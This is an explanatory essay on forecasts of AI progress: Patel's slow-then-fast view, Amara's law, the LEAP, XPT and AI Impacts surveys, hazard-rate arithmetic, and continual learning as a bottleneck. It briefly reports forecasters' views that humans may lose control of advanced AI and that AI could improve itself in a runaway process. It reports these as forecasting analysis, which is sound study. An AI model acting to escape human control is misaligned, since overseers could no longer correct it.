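# Forecasts of AI progress over the coming decades: why many expect little soon and a great deal later

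## What the forecasts predict and what a slow start followed by fast change means

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of when AI systems will reach stated levels of ability and how much the economy and everyday life will change as a result. Forecasters disagree widely about both, but many expect AI to have fairly little effect over the next three years and to transform the world within thirty.

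In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish" about the short term and "explosively bullish" about the long term. He expected AI models to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but not to have automated all knowledge work. He also expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across nearly all non-physical work, within "the next decade or two". He is no longer cautious about the short term. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published in November, he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. Other forecasters have changed their views less, and the reasons he gave in 2025 still need to be addressed.

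In this debate, an optimist is someone who expects fast progress and a pessimist is someone who expects slow progress, whether or not they think the result will be good. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, counts as an optimist because he expects AI to surpass human experts very soon, even though he thinks people will probably lose control of it unless AI companies slow down.

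### Ability, use and effect

Change can be slow or fast in what AI systems can do, in their diffusion, and in their effect on output and jobs. Diffusion means how widely people use the systems and how far they rearrange their work to do so.

A person can consistently expect AI's abilities to grow quickly and its effects to grow slowly. In December 2025, Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive as quickly as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as quickly as the pessimists predicted. As evidence, he pointed to revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he estimated that AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude below what a true substitute for those workers would earn. He now forecasts faster progress but still sees a version of this gap. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) remarks that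 GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, but cannot do the job of his video editor.

Economists tend to point to friction to explain why a technology becomes capable before it becomes useful. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics of new technology, lists the obstacles inside an ordinary organisation: procurement, compatibility checks, training, and staff who like their existing routines. Its best example is VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the diagnostic help, but the coloured overlays won them over, because they could show these to reluctant patients to persuade them to have a filling. The company learned this only by dealing with dentists.

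Patel thinks friction is an excuse. He argues, taking the point from the researcher Steven Byrnes, that skilled immigrants start work in a new economy at once. An AI with the same abilities would be easier to take on than a person, he says, because it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes. He concludes that if firms are not hiring such systems, the systems must lack something. This argument is strong for AI that could fill a whole job but much weaker for software that does a fifth of one, because somebody then has to redesign the other four fifths. The column describes the second case. If Patel is right, use should jump once AI gains the missing ability, whereas if friction is the cause, effects will lag behind ability even then.

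AI systems also have different abilities, which can improve at different rates. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman within a few years at engineering the large computer systems on which AI runs, but he does not expect this to make them "dramatically different in nature".

### Checkable tasks and time horizons

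Much of this unevenness depends on whether a task is checkable, meaning that a person or program can score the result quickly and reliably. Proofs and code with tests are examples. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training process strengthens whatever led to the right answers. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls the hope in early 2025 that skill gained this way in mathematics and coding would spread to messier work. That mostly did not happen that year. Models became much better at mathematics, but they did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organise a successful event.

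The best-known measure of ability also rests largely on checkable work. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a five-hour horizon has about even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours, however long the model itself takes. A model that fails half of such tasks is still some way from being able to do an employee's job.

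Horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026 the record on METR's software tasks was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the next model in the same series reached about twelve hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's set held few very long tasks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

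### What a timeline is

Cotra's own forecast shows how to state a prediction properly. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She had fixed the date and spread her probability over the possible quantities. (By March she already thought the forecast much too cautious.)

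A timeline fixes a milestone and spreads the probability over dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%. Some probability may be left over for "never". Quoting one date from a timeline can mislead badly. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a 2022 survey of 33 superforecasters, people who have scored well at predicting mostly political events. Their median answer was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, which makes 2048 their lower quartile and leaves a 75% chance that AGI would come later or never.

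Comparing medians can mislead in the same way. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, while Kokotajlo expects AI superior to human experts in 2027. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they compare their odds of a software-only singularity, a runaway process in which AI improves AI software without needing more computing hardware. Erdil gives it 10–20% over the next three years and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Although their dates are 13 years apart, they agreed that the gap between these odds was not enormous, and that either number is alarming.

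A timeline can also be described by its hazard rate, which is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the hazard in year *i* is *h*ᵢ, the chance that the milestone has still not arrived after *n* years is (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ). Suppose two forecasters both have a median fourteen years away. The first has a hazard of 7.2% a year for three years and 4.2% a year after that, while the second has 2% a year for three years and 5.6% a year after that. Both reach 50% in year fourteen, but the first gives the milestone a 20% chance of arriving within three years and the second gives it 6%. A falling hazard fits the view that AI will either arrive soon or take a long time, while a rising hazard fits the view that it is unlikely to arrive in the next few years but becomes more likely later.

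### Which milestone?

These numbers are hard to interpret unless the forecaster defines the event being predicted, which is usually AGI, a term with no agreed definition. In 2025 Patel defined it as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. FutureSearch, which tracks the published timelines of named researchers, defines it as AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. The forecasting site Metaculus has used a definition that 80,000 Hours criticises as too strict in one way and too loose in another. It includes robotics, which an AI might lack while being able to do any office job, but omits long projects and original scientific insight, so an AI might meet it and still be unable to do most remote work.

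Full automation of remote work is a clearer milestone. It is reached when AI can do every job that a person can do through a computer. This is a strict standard, because the last few occupations that are hard to automate can delay it for years.

The AI Futures Project tracks a narrower milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a system might still be a poor video editor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The two dates are close because the forecasters expect superhuman AI researchers to build the broader system quickly.

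Very fast economic growth is the most demanding of the common milestones, since AI must be capable enough, be put to use, and affect the economy. In Fundrise's *onward episode 38 transcript*, Patel says that AGI should bring growth of "tens of percent". An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in a little over two and a half.

People talk past one another about timelines more often than they notice. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other events that a timeline might refer to, including the first impact in the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two forecasters who expect the same course of events could give dates years apart because they are dating different events.

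### Amara's law

The idea that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run is much older than the current debate about AI. It is usually called Amara's law, after Roy Amara, an American engineer and forecaster who was president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank.

Nobody seems to have found when Amara first said it. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the wording to 1978. In a note that Ridley prints in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, guessed that it came from a report from the 1960s or 1970s. Saffo adds that Amara did not name the law and was a little uncomfortable with the honour, and that vaguer versions go back to the early 1900s. In 1965, the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider called a similar saying "a modern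 maxim". His version compared one year with five or ten. Bill Gates's version, which the quotation collection WIST (2023) traces to the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, compared two years with ten.

The Digitopoly column explains the slow start and the later fast change separately. Enthusiasts overlook the friction that delays early effects and the way later changes build on one another. The MP3 format worked, but the music business had no licences or payment systems for it, and for some years digital music looked like a long legal dispute. Streaming came later, after companies had put the licences and payment systems in place.

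Simple arithmetic gives much the same pattern. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. An excited forecaster correctly guesses that it will reach 32 in year five, but assumes that it grows by 6.2 every year, both before and after that point.

| Year | Straight-line forecast | Actual quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 19.6 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 44.4 | 128 |
| 10 | 63 | 1,024 |

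In year three the forecast is about two and a half times too high, so progress seems disappointing. In year ten it is sixteen times too low. Replacing the line with the curve corrects both errors by lowering the forecast for the early years and raising it for the later ones. Expecting slow change at first and fast change later is therefore at least logically consistent.

Amara's law does not show that the prediction is right about AI. The first half of the law depends on the forecaster's line starting out too steep. Someone who extends the present rate of change in a straight line will be too low from the first year, with no early disappointment. The law also leaves the length of the short run undefined. Gates puts it at two years, while Ridley reckons that expectations come right at about fifteen. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Gates's period is over and Ridley's runs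 to 2037. The usual examples, such as electricity, railways and the internet, are all technologies that did transform something. Saffo says that Amara himself thought of the law as a rule of thumb.

### Four views of the pace

Forecasters who accept all this arithmetic still divide into roughly four camps. In December 2025, Patel held the slow-then-fast view, that effects will stay modest for some years, until AI gains an ability or a resource it now lacks, and then become enormous. Lifland and colleagues hold the fast-now view, that AI will take over AI research within a year or two and gain most other abilities soon after. Wiblin describes a third possibility, fast now or much later: the industry can keep drawing chips, electricity and skilled staff away from the rest of the economy until roughly 2032, and if AGI has not come by then, progress will slow. The gradual view is that change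 will not speed up suddenly at any date, because slow adoption and the tasks that are hardest to automate will limit its pace throughout.

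## What experts, superforecasters and the public expect at each horizon

The people who argue for these four views are mostly specialists who have thought about AI timelines for years, while surveys cover much larger groups. In most surveys, experts and superforecasters give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by around the middle of the century or somewhat later, and a small chance of arriving in the next few years. The American public expects slower progress than the experts do, and staff at one leading AI company expect much faster progress.

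### AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same people a new set of questions every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The launch report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

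The Forecasting Research Institute asked this panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and superforecasters gave the same figure. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

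Assuming AGI comes this century, the experts' median date for it is 2050. Dropping that assumption means multiplying the probabilities by 0.8, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

The panellists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, so strictly they were forecasting opinion. If the panel is slow to agree, AGI could meet the definition for years before the question resolves. A footnote in the same post describes the milestone differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher standard of skill over a vaguer set of tasks.

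The institute had asked a similar question four years earlier, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the results on AI. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The median expert gave 3%, 45.5% and 85%. Only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered for each date, and just five of those experts specialised in AI. The forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

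AI researchers gave an earlier date for what looks like a harder milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues, the third in a series of surveys associated with the research group AI Impacts. Taken together, the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These tasks include plumbing and surgery, which LEAP's definition leaves out. But when asked about every *occupation*, the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116.

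### The chance in any one year

Hazard rates, which give the chance of AGI arriving in a given year if it has not already arrived, make these forecasts easier to compare. The XPT superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and a 20.5% chance by 2050, so the chance of still having no AGI falls from 99% to 79.5%. Dividing 0.795 by 0.99 gives 0.803, the chance of no AGI by 2050 if there is none by 2030. The twentieth root of 0.803 is 0.989, so each of those twenty years has, on average, a 98.9% chance of passing without AGI, which is a hazard of 1.1%.

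In general, if *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the chances that the milestone has still not arrived at the start and at the end of a period of *n* years, the average hazard is

*h* = 1 − (*S*₂ / *S*₁)^(1/*n*)

The same calculation works for each of the other forecasts.

| Forecast | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, AGI | 0.1% to 2030, 1.1% to 2050, 2.3% to 2100 |
| XPT experts, AGI | 0.4% to 2030, 2.8% to 2050, 2.5% to 2100 |
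| LEAP experts, AGI | 1.7% to 2039, 2.6% to 2050, 2.7% to 2065, 2.0% to 2100 |
| AI researchers, every task | 2.6% to 2027, 2.9% to 2047 |
| AI researchers, every occupation | 0.7% to 2037, 0.7% to 2116 |

The XPT superforecasters' row fits the slow-then-fast view. They thought AGI, if it had not already arrived, was about eighteen times as likely to arrive in a typical year after 2050 as in a typical year of the 2020s. The LEAP experts' hazard also rises, but much less, and it falls again after 2065. The fall makes sense because if AGI has still not arrived by then, something must be holding it back and may continue to do so. LEAP's first period is long, so the hazard over the next two or three years could be much lower than the 1.7% average up to 2039.

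Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds more than experts have. The XPT's experts gave AGI a 45.5% chance by 2050, and LEAP's experts now give it 40%. Superforecasters went from 20.5% by 2050 in the XPT to 40% by 2047 in LEAP. The two surveys used different people and definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that superforecasters have moved most of the way to the experts' earlier estimate.

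The researchers' hazards hardly rise, perhaps partly because of how Grace and colleagues combined the answers. They fitted a curve to each respondent's forecast and then averaged the curves, whereas the XPT and LEAP figures are medians. Suppose nine people give AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and the tenth gives it 91%. The median is 1% and the mean is 10%. A small minority who expect AGI very soon can therefore raise the mean without affecting the median.

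Another drawback of medians is that the person in the middle for 2030 may not be the person in the middle for 2050, so a hazard rate calculated from the two may not match anyone's opinion. The rates in the table are precise enough to distinguish a steep rise from a flat line, but not 2.6% from 2.7%.

### Why similar questions get different answers

The 69-year gap between "every task" and "every occupation" is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Both also excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The gap was even larger in earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

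Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions, one of which is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. That instruction probably explains little of the gap. The forecast for occupations reaches only about 16% by 2047, against 50% for tasks. For disruption alone to explain this, respondents would have to put its chance at about two in three.

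The other difference is a more promising explanation. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for it too. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's job, and then an even harder one to automate, is likely to give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract. People may also feel that a job involves more than the tasks on its list, such as noticing what needs doing next and answering for the result. If so, the answers about occupations reflect a real doubt, much like Patel's about his video editor.

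Grace and colleagues got different answers to the same question depending on how they asked for the forecast. They asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach given probabilities, and the other half how probable the outcome was by given dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The chance of machines that can do every task reached 50% after 17 years in the forecasts of people who gave years, and after 34 in those of people who gave probabilities. A third method used researchers' estimates of how far their own area had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years.

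The XPT forecasters were no more consistent. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI that could cheaply and fully substitute for human labour, or that would transform the world as much. Their answers about when Bostrom would accept that AGI exists imply a chance close to 50% by the same year, assuming a constant hazard rate after 2050. Bostrom might accept a less capable system as AGI, but it is hard to believe that this explains the whole gap. In the same survey, about 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years, only two years later than 2070. They also gave a median chance of about 3.8% to a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070, but 3% by 2100, although an event cannot be less likely to have happened by the later date. Hadshar notes that participants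 in this survey had no incentive to be accurate and did not discuss their answers.

Comparing answers to one question over time is therefore safer than comparing answers to two different questions. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' median date for every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. In 2023 it moved to 2047, and their median date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions. Of the 18 particular tasks that the researchers had dated in 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023.

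### What experts expect AI to do to the world

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute also asked LEAP panellists to divide their probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale ranks technologies by how much they change society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

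Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The outcome superforecasters most often chose as likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. Experts now give a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, including 11% for the highest level. Most individual forecasts changed little, with about three quarters staying within one point of the earlier forecast, 15% rising by more than a point and 11% falling by more than a point.

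LEAP's experts are much more cautious about economic growth. In June and July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about an extreme scenario of rapid progress up to 2030, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports that the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 in that scenario, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. At 5%, an economy doubles in 14 years instead of 35. That would be remarkable by historical standards, but it is far below the growth of "tens of percent" that Patel expects from AGI. The median expert gives only a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. For developing economies, the median forecast is about 6%, the same as their average in the 2000s. Some panellists feared that AI and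 robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

The median expert expects US life expectancy to rise from 79 to 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and to 85 if it is slow. They also expect annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 in 2050 under rapid progress, and to 1.65 million under slow progress. Many panellists doubted that new treatments would help much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems cause so many of these deaths.

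The XPT shows an even wider gap between forecasts of AI ability and of economic growth. Superforecasters thought it about 75% likely that Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, but their median chance of even one year of world economic growth above 15% by then was 2.75%. The experts' median for such a year was 19%. Either these superforecasters expected severe obstacles to limit AGI's effect on the economy, or they thought Bostrom would apply the term to fairly modest systems. Their growth forecasts look closer to the gradual view than to the slow-then-fast one.

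AI researchers also expect a delay between the arrival of very capable AI and its largest effects. Grace and colleagues asked them to suppose that machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

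Few panellists think AI will be harmless in the meantime. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, they gave even odds that it would happen by 2035. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 31% chance of such an event by 2035, higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that the panel's experts give. The causes panellists most often imagined were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, neither of which requires AGI.

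### The public and the people who build AI

On most questions, the public expects less progress than experts do, and expects it later. LEAP's spring 2026 survey included a question about METR's time horizons, measured at 80% success instead of the usual 50%. The median superforecaster expected a model to manage eight-hour software tasks at that rate by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Forecasts for the end of 2026 were closer, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR had already credited a model with just over three hours before the survey closed.

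Experts' median date for AGI is about twenty years after their date for AI that can reliably do a day's work in software. They apparently regard software tasks as a small part of what AGI must do. Forecasters can therefore agree about test results and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, than people who expected it later. But it also gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree mainly over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

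The widest gap is between the public and the staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports both groups' answers to mostly the same questions. A Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff, all surveyed in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, but 91% of staff and 39% of US adults said AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, measured in hours, while employed US adults expected 28%. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers.

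Some of this gap may come from self-interest, since Anthropic's employees have a stake in the company's success. People who expect little from AI are also unlikely to apply for a job there. But the two groups also differ in how much they say AI helps them now. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task it suits takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Many jobs at an AI company involve writing code, which is among the work that AI does best, so the staff may be right about their own work even if their experience is a poor guide to other people's jobs.

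Sacher and colleagues also found that, among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups. They take this to mean that staff and the public share roughly the same theory of the labour market, and disagree mainly because they have had different experiences of what AI can do.

Sacher and colleagues then fed each person's answers into an economic model. The Korean summary reports a median US growth rate in 2030 of 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for Anthropic staff, with beliefs about time savings contributing most to the difference. The public's figure is suspiciously high because it slightly exceeds what LEAP's experts expect for advanced economies in 2050 after rapid AI progress, although the public is less bullish than experts on most other questions. The most likely explanation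 is that the model turns saved time into more output than people assume when they forecast growth directly. The 17.1% is therefore better read as the model's result given staff beliefs about tasks than as the staff's own growth forecast.

LEAP's early results cast some doubt on the idea that people inside the industry expect faster AI progress than other experts do. The institute compared its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on the first three rounds of questions and found a statistically significant difference in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance alone would produce. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the comparison could easily miss a difference that exists mainly inside a few companies.

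### Who answers, and what they think the question is

None of these groups is an obvious authority on the 2050s. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents know a great deal about AI research but may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. In all three surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave significantly earlier dates for machines that can do every task than those who took it in North America. Superforecasters earned their record mainly on short-range questions, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that they are as skilled over decades or on technical subjects.

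It is also hard to reward anyone for being right about 2100. In the XPT, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to think hard now, but it also encourages those with unusual views to move towards the crowd, even if the crowd is wrong.

A related type of question led to a mistake in LEAP's first report. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at that date, choose each scenario as the best match. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs, and household robots could make coffee. In the rapid one, AI could write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. The institute then wrongly reported the average answer for the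 rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability experts gave it.

The pseudonymous writer titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025) that a predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose one panellist sees a 60% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 40% chance of progress so slow that nobody will. This person's probability of rapid progress is 60%, but the most likely vote share is 100%. Suppose another panellist is certain that 23% will choose "rapid". We can't tell from that answer how likely the panellist thinks rapid progress is. Titotal adds that many respondents probably misread the question because it was long and complicated, so the survey's 23% is likely to be a mixture of vote shares and probabilities.

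The institute corrected the wording in its report and launch post. It defended its preference for questions it can score, and said the error left the main findings intact. Titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario. The 2026 question about AGI does not have the same fault, because panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree that AGI exists. The forecasts of growth and life expectancy do not have it either, because the institute told panellists which scenario to assume.

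## Slow until AI can learn on the job

Surveys show when people expect AGI but rarely why. In his 2025 essays, Dwarkesh Patel argued for expecting a slow start because AI models lack continual learning, an ability that makes people worth employing. Continual learning means gaining lasting skill and knowledge from work while doing it.

### No better after six months

In the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025), Patel wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his business. He wanted models to make automatic transcripts readable, find clips worth posting and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten. A new employee might do no better at first, but would improve over the following months in a way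 the model would not.

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so whatever it picks up in a session lasts only as long as its context, the text it can take into account at one time. Patel noticed that about four paragraphs into an essay, after he had rewritten a model's bad suggestions, it would begin to make good ones. When the session ended, it lost what it had learned.

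Patel thinks written notes carry too little over from one session to the next. He imagines teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending them away and writing down their mistakes for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. He had seen a similar problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which summarises long sessions to save space. After summarising, it often undid an improvement he had worked out with the model, because the summary left out the reason for it.

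He concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on each kind of office task to automate them all within five years.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks much of Patel's trouble came from not trying hard enough. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his reply to the essay, he suggests giving the model a curated set of past edits at the start of every session. A programmer can record the reason for an improvement in a code comment, where the model will see it. Mowshowitz also points out that training people is expensive. Many employees bring in less than they cost for years, and American doctors need four years of medical school and four of residency after college. Few firms would spend that much adapting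 an AI tool that a better model may soon replace, but it would become worthwhile if progress stalled.

This is a good answer to the 25% estimate, which assumes that progress has stalled. It is less convincing about Patel's video editors, who noticed for themselves what worked and didn't need anyone to curate examples. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that he thought something other than learning was holding AI back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, models could not yet match what a person could do in three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at working independently. Models have since completed METR software tasks that take people well over three hours, but Patel still cannot hand over his video editing, so learning does seem to be a separate obstacle, at least for his kind of work.

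### Training in one skill at a time

In December 2025, Patel added an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They were paying a supply chain of other firms to build practice environments that teach models skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, because they will pick up Excel as a new employee does, and that if they won't, AGI is not close.

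He saw the same thing in robotics. People need very little practice to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware must be good enough. Yet companies had to go into a thousand different homes to gather data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and the biologist would be doing something else the next week. Building a training process for every such task would cost more than it saved. People are valuable because they can learn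 these tasks from a few words of explanation and some practice.

The macrophage example is stronger than the argument about spending. A company that expects human-like learning in three years could still earn money until then from a model that is good at Excel, and if it does not sell one, a competitor will. The spending is therefore evidence that companies did not expect such learning within months, but it is weak evidence about whether they expected it by 2028 or 2030. Patel considered a related reply, that it is more efficient to train a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted this for browsers and other standard tools, but thought that people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

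Another reply, from some people who expected AGI within five years, was that companies only had to train a superhuman AI researcher, because a million copies of it could then work out how to make AI learn from experience. Patel found this "super implausible". People had been working on the problem for most of a century, and he could not see how a system without a child's ability to learn would solve it. He gave up this objection eleven months later.

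Patel also did not expect companies to get around the problem by doing far more reinforcement learning. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, had improved along a smooth and well-documented trend as companies used more computing power, but there was no comparable public trend for reinforcement learning. Patel cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who had estimated from published charts that companies would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next.

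### What Patel was willing to bet

A missing ability would explain why models became impressive faster than they became useful, but it is also a convenient explanation. Patel admitted that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He thought it reasonable to conclude that jobs involve more than he had realised. He even expected to be saying in 2030, after much progress on continual learning, that AI still needed "X, Y, and Z". Someone who reasons like this can explain away any disappointment, so his dated bets are a better test of the view.

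In June 2025 he made two forecasts, giving each even odds. By 2028, AI would be able to do his small firm's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing people for missing invoices. By 2032, it would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

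Patel's date for taxes was later than that of two Anthropic researchers, who expected such a system by the end of 2026. He gave three reasons for doubting them. A model would have to work for perhaps two hours before anyone could score the attempt, there was no large collection of recorded computer use to train on, and even simple ideas take a long time to get working. For example, two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

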